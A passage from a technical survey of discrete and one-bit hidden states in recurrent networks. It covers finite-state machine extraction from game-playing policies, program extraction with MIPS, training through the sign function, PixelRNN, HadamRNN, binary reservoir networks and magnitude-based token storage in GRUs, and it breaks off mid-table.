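A stronger test of a partition is to make the network run on it. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, did this for networks that choose actions in games. They recorded a trained network's hidden states and trained an autoencoder to compress and reconstruct them. Its middle layer, the bottleneck, consists of units that can only output −1, 0 or 1. To make zero easier to learn, they replaced tanh in that layer with

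$$\phi(x) = 1.5\tanh(x) + 0.5\tanh(-3x),$$

whose slope at zero is $1.5 - 1.5 = 0$, and then rounded the result.

They inserted the autoencoder into the recurrent loop, so that every hidden state passed through the discrete code before the next step. A second bottleneck discretized the observations. This is closed-loop replacement with a learned code instead of signs. Its advantage is that the decoder turns each code back into a real-valued state similar to the network's usual states. Where performance dropped, they fine-tuned the network to reproduce its original action probabilities.

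On the Tomita grammars, they extracted machines from a 10-unit GRU with bottlenecks of two sizes.

| Grammar | 8 code units: states before and after minimisation | 16 code units: states before and after minimisation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 → 2 | 28 → 2 |
| 3 | 34 → 5 | 39 → 5 |
| 7 | 25 → 5 | 107 → 5 |
| 5 | 192 → 115 | 316 → 4 |

In the first three rows, the initial number of states depends on the code, as Kolen would expect, but the final number doesn't. The fifth grammar is an exception, because with 8 code units its machine was only 96% accurate and ended with 115 states, although the language needs four. Even a few wrong transitions can stop equivalent states from merging, so the count mostly reflects errors in the extraction.

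Koul and colleagues also applied the method to six Atari games, using GRUs with 32 hidden units and bottlenecks of 64 or 128 units. The codes were longer than the hidden states, but the networks used only a tiny fraction of the possible patterns. In Pong, a 64-unit code allows about $3 \times 10^{30}$ patterns, of which fewer than 400 occurred. Minimisation reduced one Pong machine to three states and ten observation symbols, and the reduced machine scored a perfect 21.

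The scores before fine-tuning are better evidence about the original networks than the scores after it. Without fine-tuning, the machines matched the original scores in Bowling and Freeway, scored 20 in Pong, and lost at most 6 points out of 100 in Boxing. In Breakout, the score fell from 773 to between 25 and 85, and recovered only to about 400 after fine-tuning. Koul and colleagues traced the remaining loss to poor reconstruction of rare situations. For example, after clearing the first board, the machine failed to press the button that starts the next one.

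Passing this test answers Kolen's objection that the cells exist only in the observer's description, because the network now depends on them. It can't show that the code is the only one that would work. For example, the machines for Bowling had 24 or 33 states depending on the bottleneck, but scored 60 either way. It also can't show that a fine-tuned network still uses its original mechanism.

### One policy, two readings

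The three-state Pong machine looks easy to interpret. A given observation leads to the same state, and so to the same action, whatever the previous state was. Koul and colleagues concluded that the network reacts to the screen without using memory.

In *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020) came to doubt that minimal machines are useful for interpretation, because minimisation had merged frames that looked quite different to a person. So they started from the unminimised machine and simplified only its diagram, for example by drawing a long chain of steps as one arrow. This left the decision points, the states where the next state depends on the observation.

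One of the Pong machines had 383 states and no decision points. Minimisation reduced it to three states, all of them decision points. It merges states that produce the same action, even if they occur at very different moments, so a merged state has several successors and only the observation determines which one follows. Minimisation therefore makes what looked like a fixed sequence of actions, independent of the screen, look like a reaction to the screen that needs no memory.

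Both explanations fit the data because the games were deterministic. If every run is the same, each frame appears at a predictable time, so you can't tell from recordings alone whether the network follows the frame or the number of steps. This is close to Kolen's point about observers, but here the ambiguity comes from the lack of variety in the data as well as from the partition.

Danesh and colleagues then removed all but one branch at each decision point and ran the machine again. In all seven Atari games, they could remove every decision point with no loss of score, including 102 in one Space Invaders machine. This shows that good play in these games doesn't require looking at the screen, but not that the original network ignored it. Establishing that would require changing the frames and seeing whether the network's actions change.

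The method gave more informative results where observations mattered. In CartPole, a pole-balancing task, the pruned machine had four states and two decision points and kept the maximum score of 500. In Lunar Lander, one machine kept 184 of its 195 decision points. Another scored 205 before minimisation but only 147 after, presumably because new runs produced combinations missing from the recorded table.

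### Bits that don't lie along the units

Both studies learned a new code instead of reading the units directly. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) shows why that can be necessary. Its method, MIPS, trains a small recurrent network on a task, looks for integers or bits in the hidden states, and then searches for formulas that reproduce the transitions. The result is a short Python program.

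For integers, MIPS assumes that each hidden state has the form $h = A k + b$, where $k$ is a vector of whole numbers, $A$ is a matrix and $b$ is an offset. In one dimension, states at 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 are separated by multiples of 1.5, so they can be written as $1.5k + 0.2$ with $k$ = 1, 2, 4 and 5. The unit's values are discrete, but they are all positive, so its sign gives no information about $k$.

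Bits can be just as badly aligned with the axes. In a network that adds two binary numbers, about 10,000 recorded states formed four tight clusters at the corners of a skewed parallelogram. The clusters represented two bits, the output digit and the carry. MIPS tried every way of assigning bit strings to the clusters and kept the one with the shortest program, which was the addition method taught in school. The new digit is the exclusive-or of the two inputs and the old carry, and the new carry is 1 if at least two of those three are 1. Trying every assignment is practical for two bits because there are only 24, but not for four bits, where there are about 21 trillion.

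Little in these networks' design favored aligning bits with units. Their update ends in a linear layer, so no tanh acts on individual hidden units, and a later layer can undo a skewed code. Michaud and colleagues suggest that skewed codes are common because they far outnumber aligned ones. They also found that a small L1 penalty on the weights sometimes aligned the lattice with the axes, which is consistent with the clean units in Oliva and Lago-Fernández's networks.

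The choice of coordinates also affects how readable an exact description is. For a network that sums the last five numbers, one program had five intertwined variables and constants such as 198 and 483. After MIPS changed the coordinates of the hidden state, the program for the same network stored the last five numbers and added them.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, meaning it produced a program with 100% accuracy. The researchers had already discarded tasks that their networks couldn't learn perfectly, so for the other 30, MIPS failed to extract a correct program from a network that had learned the task. Some failed because noise or non-linearity put a few wrong integers in the table. Others, such as finding the most frequent number in a sequence, failed because the network computed with continuous quantities. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model given examples of each task, solved 30, and MIPS solved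 13 that GPT-4 Turbo didn't.

### Coarser states than the automaton's

A network may also have recognisable discrete states, but fewer than the smallest automaton has. Michalenko and colleagues found that their decoders weren't very good at identifying that automaton's states, and got worse as the automata grew. They then merged pairs of automaton states into "superstates", choosing at each step the pair that most improved decoding.

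Merging states always makes decoding easier, and decoding is always perfect when only one state remains, so random merging served as the baseline. The chosen merges gave more accurate decoding than random ones, and only a few were usually enough for high accuracy. In a language of simple e-mail addresses, the procedure soon merged two states that both read a run of letters from a to d, at different places in the address. In a language of dates, it tended to merge states that correspond to the same position in the string.

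The networks cannot have found a simpler machine for the same language, because two states of a minimal automaton always differ on some future input. A network that treated two such states as one would misclassify some strings, and Michalenko and colleagues' superstate machines do accept extra strings. Their networks had learned from 1,000 examples per language and only had to reach a threshold accuracy, so they may have learned an approximation. Or they may have kept the distinction in a form the decoders did not detect. Swapping hidden states between the two supposed members of a superstate would help decide between these explanations.

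### How an automaton forms during training

van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, watched discrete states appear. They trained a recurrent network with 100 ReLU units to report the parity of every sequence of up to ten bits, and extracted an automaton after each pass through the data. At first it had few states and random outputs. It then grew into a tree, with separate states for separate sequences, which fitted the training data but said nothing about longer ones. Around the time the training loss reached zero, states began to merge. Once the automaton became finite, the network was correct on all the lengths they tested, up to 10,000.

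They explain the merging by continuity. Suppose two sequences require the same output and the network is right about only one of them. Moving the hidden state of the other towards it also moves the prediction towards the right answer, so gradient descent can reduce the loss by bringing the two together. In their simplified model of two nearby states, the final squared distance is

$$D^2 = \frac{A}{2} + \sqrt{\frac{A^2}{4} + B^2}.$$

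$B$ is zero only if the two sequences require the same outputs after every continuation in the training data. If the required outputs differ after at least one of these continuations, $D$ stays above zero and the states remain separate. If they match after all of them, the formula gives $D = 0$ whenever $A$ is negative, which happens if the states start close together and the data contain enough continuations.

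This comes closest to directly answering Kolen's first premise. He objected that researchers group states by distance when they should group them by their future outputs, and here training made the two groupings agree. All 103,460 pairs of states that merged in the experiment matched on every future output. But the evidence comes from one simple task, and the model leaves out interactions through shared weights.

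The states also merged without added noise, and without saturation, since ReLU units have no upper limit. Merrill and Tsilivis had seen a similar effect in tanh networks, where the number of extracted states tended to fall with further training after accuracy reached 100%, and they suggested saturation as one explanation. Van Rossem and Saxe's result shows that merging doesn't require saturation. Their states merged because they coincided, no matter where in the space, and the signs of the units had no special role.

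The finished automaton still had redundant states. According to the model, a pair of states merges only if

$$C < N\,G^{\,n-m},$$

where $C$ is a constant that depends on the network, $N$ is the number of continuations, $m$ is the length of the shorter sequence, $n$ is the length of the shortest continuation, and $G$, which is below 1, is the factor by which each step initially shrinks distances. Longer sequences make the right-hand side larger, so they merge first. Short ones may never merge, even when the task doesn't need to distinguish them.

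## Networks built with one-bit hidden units

If every hidden unit can output only plus or minus one, the hidden states are discrete by construction, so there is no need to cluster them or divide the state space into cells. Training is harder, however, because gradient descent needs nonzero gradients and the sign function is flat everywhere except at zero.

### Training through the sign function

The straight-through estimator keeps the sign function in the forward pass, where the network computes its outputs, and substitutes another slope in the backward pass, where the training program computes the gradients of the loss $C$. For a unit with pre-activation $z$, Hubara and colleagues use the rule

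$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial z} \approx \begin{cases} \partial C / \partial s & \text{if } |z| \le 1, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $s$ is the unit's output. This is the slope of the "hard tanh", a function that equals $z$ between −1 and 1 and is flat outside that range. Without the cut-off, their networks did significantly worse. But the cut-off also stops learning wherever $|z|$ exceeds 1, and towards the end of training that was true almost everywhere. Widening the range and retraining raised the accuracy of one image classifier by 1.5 percentage points.

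Suppose a one-bit unit has a weight of 0.3 on its own previous output, which was +1. The input contributes −0.5, so the pre-activation is −0.2 and the unit outputs −1. If the correct output is +1 and the loss is $\frac{1}{2}(s-1)^2$, the slope of the loss with respect to the output $s$ is −2. The straight-through estimator passes this slope unchanged to the pre-activation, and multiplying it by the previous output gives a gradient of −2 for the weight. With a learning rate of 0.04, each update adds 0.08 to the weight.

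| Updates so far | Weight | Pre-activation | Output | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | −0.20 | −1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.38 | −0.12 | −1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.46 | −0.04 | −1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.54 | 0.04 | +1 | 0 |

The first two updates don't change the output, and they help only because the weight is a real number that can accumulate small changes. If the pre-activation had started at −1.2, the estimated gradient would have been zero and training on this example would never have corrected the unit.

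The steep tanh that *PixelRNN* uses in the backward pass has no such hard limit. Its slope is $m(1 - \tanh^2(mz))$, where $m$ sets the steepness. For $m = 2$, the slope is 1.71 at a pre-activation of −0.2 and 0.06 at −1.2, so a unit far on the wrong side of zero still learns, but slowly. *PixelRNN* reports that this was more robust than the straight-through estimator.

The name "straight-through" isn't used consistently. *A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) distinguishes two meanings, treating the slope as 1 and a gradient estimate derived for units that output random bits. Hubara and colleagues also use random bits to justify their estimator. If a unit outputs +1 with probability $(z+1)/2$, limited to the range from 0 to 1, and −1 otherwise, its average output is exactly the hard tanh of $z$. In a wide layer, the random parts of many such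 outputs mostly cancel when the next unit adds them up, so Hubara and colleagues argue that one can ignore the randomness and use the slope of the average.

The deterministic sign function has no randomness to cancel, so the argument doesn't strictly apply to it. However, according to *A Principled Bayesian Framework*, a substitute slope can be seen as approximating the true gradient of a different, noisy network. For the hard tanh, the noise would be a random number between −1 and 1 added to each pre-activation. Training then improves the noisy network, in the hope that the noiseless one improves with it.

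This has worked well enough in practice to remain in use. *Energy-Efficient Supervised Learning with a Binary Stochastic Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2025) describes the version with a slope of 1 as the de facto method for units with random binary outputs. *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) still uses Hubara and colleagues' clipped rule, though only in feedforward layers.

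### Why the errors compound over time

In a recurrent network, the gradient for an early input is multiplied by the substitute slope once per time step, so any error in the slope compounds. The simplest case is a one-bit latch with no input, $s' = \mathrm{sign}(w s)$. Any positive $w$ holds the bit forever, so flipping the first bit would flip every later one.

The estimated influence of an early bit decays, although both latches store the bit perfectly. With $w = 0.9$, the pre-activation stays inside the range where the estimator passes gradients, and each step multiplies the gradient by 0.9, so only 0.5% is left after 50 steps. With $w = 2$, the pre-activation is outside that range and the gradient is zero after a single step. The estimator would therefore miss most of the early bit's effect in the first latch and all of it in the second.

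The estimate can also be far too large. A unit with weights of 3 and −2.5 from two units both at +1 has a pre-activation of 0.5, which is inside the range, so it passes gradients back multiplied by 3 and −2.5. *Recurrent Neural Networks With Limited Numerical Precision* (Ott, Lin and colleagues, 2016) reports this kind of growth in recurrent networks with one-bit weights and ReLU units. The matrix of derivatives of each hidden state with respect to the previous one had a largest eigenvalue of around 2.5 at every step. Ten steps in the same direction would multiply a gradient by about 9,500.

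The hidden states in those networks also grew exponentially. States made of one-bit units can't grow, because every state of $n$ units has length $\sqrt{n}$, but the estimated gradients can still explode.

Errors in the state also behave differently with one-bit units. In a saturated tanh network, a small error usually shrinks at the next step, but a one-bit unit's output is either right or wrong by 2. The error disappears if all the next pre-activations stay on the correct side of zero, but it may instead flip several other units, each by the full amount. The outcome depends on the weights, and the experiments on random networks described later measure it directly.

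### The cost of low precision in language models

Hubara and colleagues set an early benchmark for low-precision recurrent networks with their results on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of newspaper text. Besides the character-level network described earlier, they trained an LSTM with 300 units to predict the next word.

| Bits per weight | Bits per activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
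| 2 | 3 | 220 |
| 3 | 4 | 110 |
| 4 | 4 | 100 |
| 32 | 32 | 97 |

Reducing precision to four bits hurts performance very little, and a 900-unit LSTM with 4-bit weights and activations matched the full-precision score of 97. Performance drops steeply below four bits. The 220 in the first row combines coarser weights with coarser activations, so it doesn't show which made the score worse. In the character-level network, 4-bit activations with 2-bit weights gave 1.67 bits per character, against 1.05 at full precision, so coarse weights are harmful on their own. The earlier comparison at 3-bit weights showed that coarse activations are too.

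None of these networks had one-bit activations. Ott and colleagues trained a network of the same size and type on the same collection and reported a full-precision score of 1.505 bits per character. The gap between the two baselines is much larger than the loss from 4-bit precision, so scores can be safely compared only within each study.

Lower precision sometimes helps. Ott and colleagues' baseline overfitted the Penn Treebank, meaning it fitted the training text too closely, and randomly rounding the weights during training improved the score to 1.372. On a larger body of text, which the same network could not fit closely enough, rounding worsened the score from 1.588 to 1.639. How much low precision hurts therefore depends on how much spare capacity a network has for its task.

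*Loss-aware Binarization of Deep Networks* tested an LSTM with one-bit activations on *War and Peace*, but the LSTM's weights were also binary, so its score doesn't show how much binarizing the activations alone hurt performance.

### PixelRNN's bits that flip

PixelRNN has a truly binary hidden state, and its update is simpler than that of most recurrent networks. At each video frame, the network computes a vector $f$ of plus and minus ones from the new image features and the old state, then multiplies it into the state entry by entry:

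$$h' = f \odot h.$$

A +1 in $f$ keeps the old bit and a −1 flips it. The state has 4,096 units in a 64 × 64 grid. Since $f$ comes from small convolutions, each of its entries depends only on a 5 × 5 neighbourhood of the old state and the features. The network resets every bit to +1 after 16 frames.

Multiplication lets a single unit track parity, as the one-bit counter that wraps around does. $f$ only has to be −1 when the input is 1 and +1 when it is 0.

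The designers compared versions with one-bit weights, features and states against versions at 32 bits. The tasks were to recognise nine hand gestures and to read the lips of people saying the digits one to four. These are the accuracies with a single layer of image features:

| Network | Gestures, 1 bit | Gestures, 32 bits | Lip reading, 1 bit | Lip reading, 32 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelRNN | 85.6% | 97.8% | 80% | 100% |
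| Simple recurrent network | 81.1% | 94.4% | 50% | 90% |
| GRU | 58.9% | 95.6% | 60% | 80% |
| LSTM | 28.9% | 91.1% | 50% | 90% |

One-bit precision lowered PixelRNN's gesture accuracy by 12 points and the LSTM's by 62. The designers attribute the collapse of the gated networks to the difficulty of training larger recurrent networks under binary constraints, which make exploding gradients worse, but they didn't test this explanation. The lip-reading results are hardly informative because only a tenth of the 96 clips were held out for testing, so each of the roughly ten test clips is worth about 10 points. The gesture test set had 90 clips.

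The choice of values for the hidden units also made a large difference. A more general version of the network scored 84.4% on gestures with values of +1 and −1, but 58.9% with 0 and 1. The designers attribute this to the fact that setting a unit to zero erases information, while flipping its sign doesn't. But in the published formulas, the version with 0 and 1 uses those values for its weights too. This leaves it with no negative connections, which alone could account for the gap.

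When the network runs on a real sensor, errors in its state build up over the 16 frames because the chip stores some values in analogue memory, which decays and adds noise. A gesture network trained without noise scored 61.1% on the chip. Training with simulated noise raised accuracy to 73.3%, still well below the results in simulation.

### HadamRNN's binary weights and graded state

Foucault, Mamalet and Malgouyres (2025), in *HadamRNN*, solve the problem of exploding states in networks with one-bit recurrent weights. They choose the weight matrix so that it can't stretch anything:

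$$W = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\,\mathrm{diag}(u)\,S.$$

$S$ is a fixed $n \times n$ Hadamard matrix, meaning that its entries are plus and minus ones and its rows are all perpendicular. The vector $u$ holds $n$ trainable signs, and $\mathrm{diag}(u)$ flips the signs of the rows of $S$ where $u$ is −1. The result is an orthogonal matrix, so it rotates or reflects the hidden state without changing its length. All its eigenvalues have magnitude 1, whereas Ott and colleagues measured 2.5. Training applies the straight-through estimator to the signs in $u$ instead of to the hidden units.

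Despite its binary weights, HadamRNN doesn't have a binary state. Its update is linear, $h' = W h + U x + b$, with no sign function or tanh. With two units and both entries of $u$ at +1,

$$W = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix},$$

which sends the state (1, 1) to (1.41, 0) even if there is no input. One step is enough to turn a binary state into a graded one, and taking signs at that point would leave the second bit to the convention for zero.

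Foucault and colleagues report the precision of the state separately. They rounded the state to 12 bits after training, with 4-bit input and output weights.

| Task | Full-precision state | 12-bit state |
|---|---|---|
| Copying 10 symbols after a 1,000-step delay (cross-entropy) | 0.00000016 | 0.00000023 |
| Handwritten digits, pixels in shuffled order | 94.88% | 94.90% |
| Handwritten digits, pixels in normal order | 96.63% | 96.34% |
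| Sentiment of film reviews | 87.43% | 87.13% |

Both versions solve the copy task almost perfectly, given that guessing the ten symbols at random gives a cross-entropy of 0.021. Foucault and colleagues say theirs is the first network with binary recurrent weights to do so at this length. On the digits, full-precision orthogonal networks with the same number of units reach 97.0% in shuffled order and 98.7% in normal order.

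Twelve bits allow 4,096 levels per unit, so these results don't show that one bit would be enough. The network plausibly needs graded values because the rotation keeps mixing old inputs into new combinations of all the units, and a decoder has to separate them 1,000 steps later.

One-bit hidden states seem to be rare in recent recurrent and state-space models. Foucault and colleagues cite one attempt to quantise state-space models, in which accuracy fell a lot below 8 bits, and the newer models discussed earlier had problems even at 4 bits or more. Foucault and colleagues suggest binary or three-valued weights for state-space models as future work, but this would again leave the precision of the state unspecified.

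### Random networks with one, three or six bits per unit

PixelRNN binarises weights and states together, so it can't show what one-bit states do on their own. In *Connectivity, Dynamics, and Memory in Reservoir Computing with Binary and Analog Neurons*, Büsing, Schrauwen and Legenstein (2010) kept the weights real-valued and changed only the number of levels each unit could output. They used reservoir computing, in which the recurrent weights stay random and only a linear readout is trained.

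The networks had 150 units. Each received input from $K$ others, chosen at random, through Gaussian weights with standard deviation $\sigma$. Each unit applied tanh to its input and rounded the result to one of $2^m$ evenly spaced levels. A one-bit unit ($m = 1$) could output only −0.5 or 0.5, a three-bit unit had 8 possible outputs, and a six-bit unit had 64. Every unit also received the same external input, a random −1 or 1 at each step.

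The main task was delayed parity, in which the network had to report whether the number of −1s among three or five consecutive past inputs was even or odd. A linear readout can't compute parity from the inputs alone, so the random network has to remember them and combine them in a useful non-linear way. Büsing and colleagues also tested 50 random yes/no functions of five past inputs. They trained a separate readout for each delay, scored it from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect), and added the scores. A network that was perfect at delays of 0, 1 and 2 and at chance beyond that would score 3.

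With one-bit or three-bit units, the best score was clearly higher for sparsely connected networks than for densely connected ones. With six-bit units the difference disappeared, and a network with any number of connections could do well if $\sigma$ was suitable. The pattern was similar for the random functions and, in the shorter conference paper by Schrauwen, Büsing and Legenstein, *On Computational Power and the Order-Chaos Phase Transition in Reservoir Computing*, for a task that required all the chosen inputs to be 1.

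Rounding noise alone doesn't explain the effect. When Büsing and colleagues added Gaussian noise to graded units, performance fell by about the same amount everywhere, and the advantage for sparse connections did not appear.

### One flipped unit

To explain the result, Büsing and colleagues compared two copies of a network that differ in one unit at the start and then receive the same inputs. The network is ordered if the difference dies out and chaotic if it persists. Small weights give order because the external input determines every unit's output, while large weights give chaos, at least when each unit has enough inputs. The networks that computed best were near the boundary between order and chaos.

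In a large one-bit network, the average number of units that one flipped unit flips at the next step determines whether a disturbance dies out (below one) or spreads (above one). The logarithm of this average is the network's Lyapunov exponent, which is negative for order and positive for chaos.

The average is easy to find when the weights are so large that the external input no longer matters. A flipped unit feeds $K$ others on average. Each of those flips only if the altered contribution is larger in size than the sum of its $K - 1$ other contributions, which for Gaussian weights gives an average of

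$$K \cdot \frac{2}{\pi} \arctan\frac{1}{\sqrt{K-1}}.$$

For $K = 2$ this is exactly 1. For smaller weights, the sum must also include the external input of ±1. The table gives the average on either side of the boundary when $\sigma$ doubles. It uses the same simplification as Büsing and colleagues, that the random connections are redrawn at every step.

| Inputs per unit | Lower $\sigma$ | Units flipped | Higher $\sigma$ | Units flipped | Limit for very large $\sigma$ |
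|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.84 | 3 | 1.08 | 1.18 |
| 24 | 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.4 | 1.85 | 3.14 |

With three inputs per unit, doubling the weights barely changes the network's behaviour, and even enormous weights make it only slightly chaotic. With 24 inputs per unit, a disturbance dies out quickly at the original weights but nearly doubles at each step when the weights are doubled. Büsing and colleagues found this sharper transition in densely connected one-bit networks.

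Graded units respond differently because a small change in one unit causes small changes in others. With random weights, the size of the total change grows or shrinks by a factor that depends on $\sigma\sqrt{K}$. Adding connections then has much the same effect as increasing the weights, so a smaller $\sigma$ can compensate. In the six-bit networks, the transition moved to smaller weights as $K$ rose but kept almost exactly the same shape.

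### Telling recent inputs from old ones

A sharp transition is a problem because the tasks have two conflicting requirements. The network must end in different states when the relevant recent inputs differ, but in similar states when only older, irrelevant inputs differ. Büsing and colleagues measured how well a network meets each requirement using the rank of a matrix, which is the number of linearly independent columns.

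Kernel quality was the rank of a matrix whose columns were a network's final states after 150 random input sequences. A high rank means that the network represents different histories in many independent ways, which gives a linear readout many features to combine. The generalisation rank was computed the same way, but from 150 sequences that shared their last three inputs and differed only before that. If the task depends only on the last three inputs, all these sequences need the same answer, so a low rank is better.

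Kernel quality and generalisation rank are both low in an ordered network and both high in a chaotic one. The useful networks lie between, where kernel quality has risen but generalisation rank hasn't. With one-bit units and $K = 3$, the two measures rise gradually as $\sigma$ grows, with a wide gap between them. With $K = 24$, they rise steeply and almost together, so by the time the network can distinguish recent inputs, old ones are already interfering. With six-bit units, the gap is about the same for sparse and dense networks.

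A second measure led to the same explanation. Büsing and colleagues calculated the average distance $d(k)$ between the final states of two copies whose inputs differ only $k$ steps back. They predicted performance from $d(2) - d(\infty)$, the effect of a recent input minus the effect that remains from the distant past. This difference reproduced the advantage of sparse connections well for one-bit networks. It was less accurate for six-bit networks, though it still showed that they perform well at every $K$.

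Sparse connections aren't always best for one-bit units. Büsing and colleagues noted that neurons in the cortex have thousands of inputs each, which seems to contradict their result, but also that these neurons are silent most of the time. When the researchers added a negative bias so that units were active (at 0.5) only 30%, 10% or 3% of the time, the best $K$ rose as activity fell, though overall performance got worse. The best $K$ grew faster than needed to keep the average number of active inputs constant, so the total input to a unit doesn't explain the shift.

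### Memory that grows with the logarithm of size

Büsing and colleagues also asked how far back a linear readout can recover the input. Let $m(k)$ be the squared correlation between the input $k$ steps ago and its best linear reconstruction from the current state, with 1 for perfect recovery. For a network of $N$ units, they proved that

$$m(k) \le \frac{N^2}{4}\,\|A^{-1}\|\,d(k)^2,$$

where $A$ is the covariance matrix of the units and the double bars measure the size of its inverse. In their approximation for one-bit networks, that size doesn't depend on $N$.

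In simulations of ordered networks, $d(k)$ shrank roughly exponentially with $k$. If it halves at every step, one more step cancels the effect of doubling $N$ on the bound, so doubling $N$ adds at most one step of memory. The length of the memory therefore grows at most logarithmically with $N$. It also grew logarithmically in simulations near the boundary with chaos, over a roughly thirtyfold range of network sizes, as did the scores for parity and random functions. The bound is not useful for chaotic networks, where $d(k)$ never falls to zero.

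Linear networks with orthogonal weights do much better at plain recall. Büsing and colleagues cite a 2004 result by White and colleagues that the memory of these networks grows in proportion to the number of units. HadamRNN also has a linear update and an orthogonal matrix. But the one-bit random networks can compute parity, which a linear state followed by a linear readout can't. Büsing and colleagues suspect a general trade-off between memory and non-linear computation, which they leave for others to formalise.

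### What carries over to trained networks

The logarithmic limit comes from the random weights, not from the one-bit units. A chain of $N$ one-bit units remembers the last $N$ inputs perfectly if the first unit copies the current input of ±1 and every other unit copies the previous output of the unit before it. This doesn't exceed the $2^N$ limit on the number of states. Training can in principle find such weights, but a random draw almost never will.

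The same objection applies to the advantage of sparse connections. A trained network can have many connections per unit and still be stable if its weights are coordinated, as in Minsky's construction, where most units receive many connections but every sum is −1, 0 or 1. The networks compared also differ in their total bits of state, since 150 six-bit units have 900 bits and 150 one-bit units have only 150. Given the logarithmic growth, six times as many one-bit units would probably have raised the scores only modestly, but Büsing and colleagues didn't make that comparison.

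Positive results about random one-bit networks transfer to trained networks more easily than limits do. If a linear readout can compute the parity of several past inputs from the state of a random one-bit network, one-bit states can't be the obstacle on that task, and a trained network should be able to do at least as well.

The experiments may matter most for choosing initial weights, since training usually starts from random ones. In a fully connected one-bit network of 300 units with large Gaussian weights, the formula above gives about 11 flipped units for every one flipped at the previous step. A small error in the initial weight scale could therefore make the network strongly chaotic, or leave it with almost no memory for training to build on. Starting with only a few connections per unit would mean the scale could be chosen less precisely. Büsing and colleagues didn't train the recurrent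 weights, so they didn't test whether this would lead to better trained networks.

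## What the magnitudes carry

One-bit units have no magnitudes, so taking their signs discards none. In a network with continuous hidden states, taking signs discards the common scale and the residual, which is what remains of the state after subtracting its best-fitting scaled sign vector. The harm depends on how the network uses the scale and the residual.

### Four roles for the residual

The residual can play at least four roles, which experiments can distinguish. In the table, an "exchange" means swapping the magnitudes of two states with the same signs, then continuing both runs on the same inputs.

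| Role | Observation that identifies it |
|---|---|
| Noise without effect | The exchange changes no output, now or later |
| Fine adjustment of output probabilities | The exchange shifts the current probabilities but leaves later predictions alone |
| Memory that later steps use | After the exchange, the later outputs of each run follow the history that supplied its magnitudes |
| Values processed under a rule that the signs select | While the signs stay fixed, the next state is always the same linear function of the magnitudes, and a change of sign changes the function |

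Removing fine adjustments usually increases the loss only slightly. Suppose a readout chooses between two symbols whose scores should differ by 2, but differ by only 1.5 when the readout uses signs. The probability of the likelier symbol drops from 88% to 82%, which adds only about 0.015 nats to the average loss. Losing memory can increase the loss far more, because a later prediction may depend on it entirely.

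The last two roles overlap, since values processed under a rule can also be memory. But under a rule, the signs hold part of the mechanism, so someone who knows the signs can tell which formula the network is applying but not which numbers go into it.

### Tokens stored at different scales

Memory stored in magnitudes is easiest to see when a network has to repeat its input. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024) trained GRUs on sequences of one to nine random tokens from a set of 30. After a marker, the network had to output the same tokens in the same order, taking each output as its next input.

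In the largest network, with 1,024 units, the gates that admit new input close sharply, at different times for different units. Each position in the sequence therefore has its own units. In a network with 64 units, all the gates close gradually and together. This network adds a given token along the same direction at every position, but with a smaller magnitude at later positions.

Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network reads it out one layer at a time. The token with the largest scale dominates the readout, so the network outputs it. When that token comes back as input, the network subtracts it from the state, and the token with the next-largest scale then dominates.

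They also built a simplified model in which each token enters at 0.4 times the scale of the one before. If all token vectors have equal length before scaling, the later ones together add at most 0.4 + 0.16 + 0.064 + … ≈ 0.67 of the length of the first, so the first always outweighs the rest combined. The same is true for any factor below 0.5.

To find out which solution each trained network used, the researchers tried to change one or more stored tokens and checked whether the network then repeated the altered sequence. For two of the tests, they learned a rotation of the hidden state and assigned the rotated coordinates to positions in the sequence, or to pairs of neighbouring tokens. They then copied the relevant coordinates from one run into another. For the onion test, they learned one vector $e$ for each symbol and a scale $s_j$ for each position $j$, and replaced a token by computing

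$$h' = h + s_j \odot (e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}}), \qquad s_j = g\,\gamma^j + \beta j + b.$$

Here $g$, $\gamma$, $\beta$ and $b$ are learned separately for each unit, and $\gamma$ lets the scale shrink exponentially with position.

| Units | Sequences repeated correctly | Success by position | Success by token pair | Success by scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 95% | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 97% | 0% | 1% | 87% |
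| 128 | 100% | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 100% | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 100% | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The researchers found only one solution, storage by scale, in the networks with 48 and 64 units. Fixing both $\gamma$ and $\beta$ at 1, so that the scale could no longer shrink exponentially, cut the success rate to 21%.

The scale test also succeeds in the large networks, even though they keep positions in separate subspaces. Csordás and colleagues suggest that this happens because the large networks' gates also close in order, which a position-dependent scale can imitate. Success on this test alone therefore doesn't identify the mechanism. For the small networks, the evidence also includes the failure of the other two tests. The method doesn't seem to be at fault, because the token-pair test worked 95% of the time in 64-unit networks trained without their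 own outputs as input. Those networks can't use their outputs to remove tokens from the hidden state, and they had learned a different code.

Probes gave a similar result. From the final state of the 64-unit onion networks, a linear probe recovered 1% of the sequences and a small non-linear network recovered 4%. A probe that subtracted one scaled token at a time recovered 97%.

### Why signs lose the second token

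Csordás and colleagues didn't test sign vectors, so the following example is an inference from their mechanism. A network could represent two tokens with the directions $a$ = (1, 1) and $b$ = (1, −1), and store the second token of a sequence at a tenth of the scale of the first.

| Sequence | State | Signs | Best scale | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, a | $a + 0.1a$ = (1.1, 1.1) | (+1, +1) | 1.1 | (0, 0) |
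| a, b | $a + 0.1b$ = (1.1, 0.9) | (+1, +1) | 1.0 | (0.1, −0.1) |

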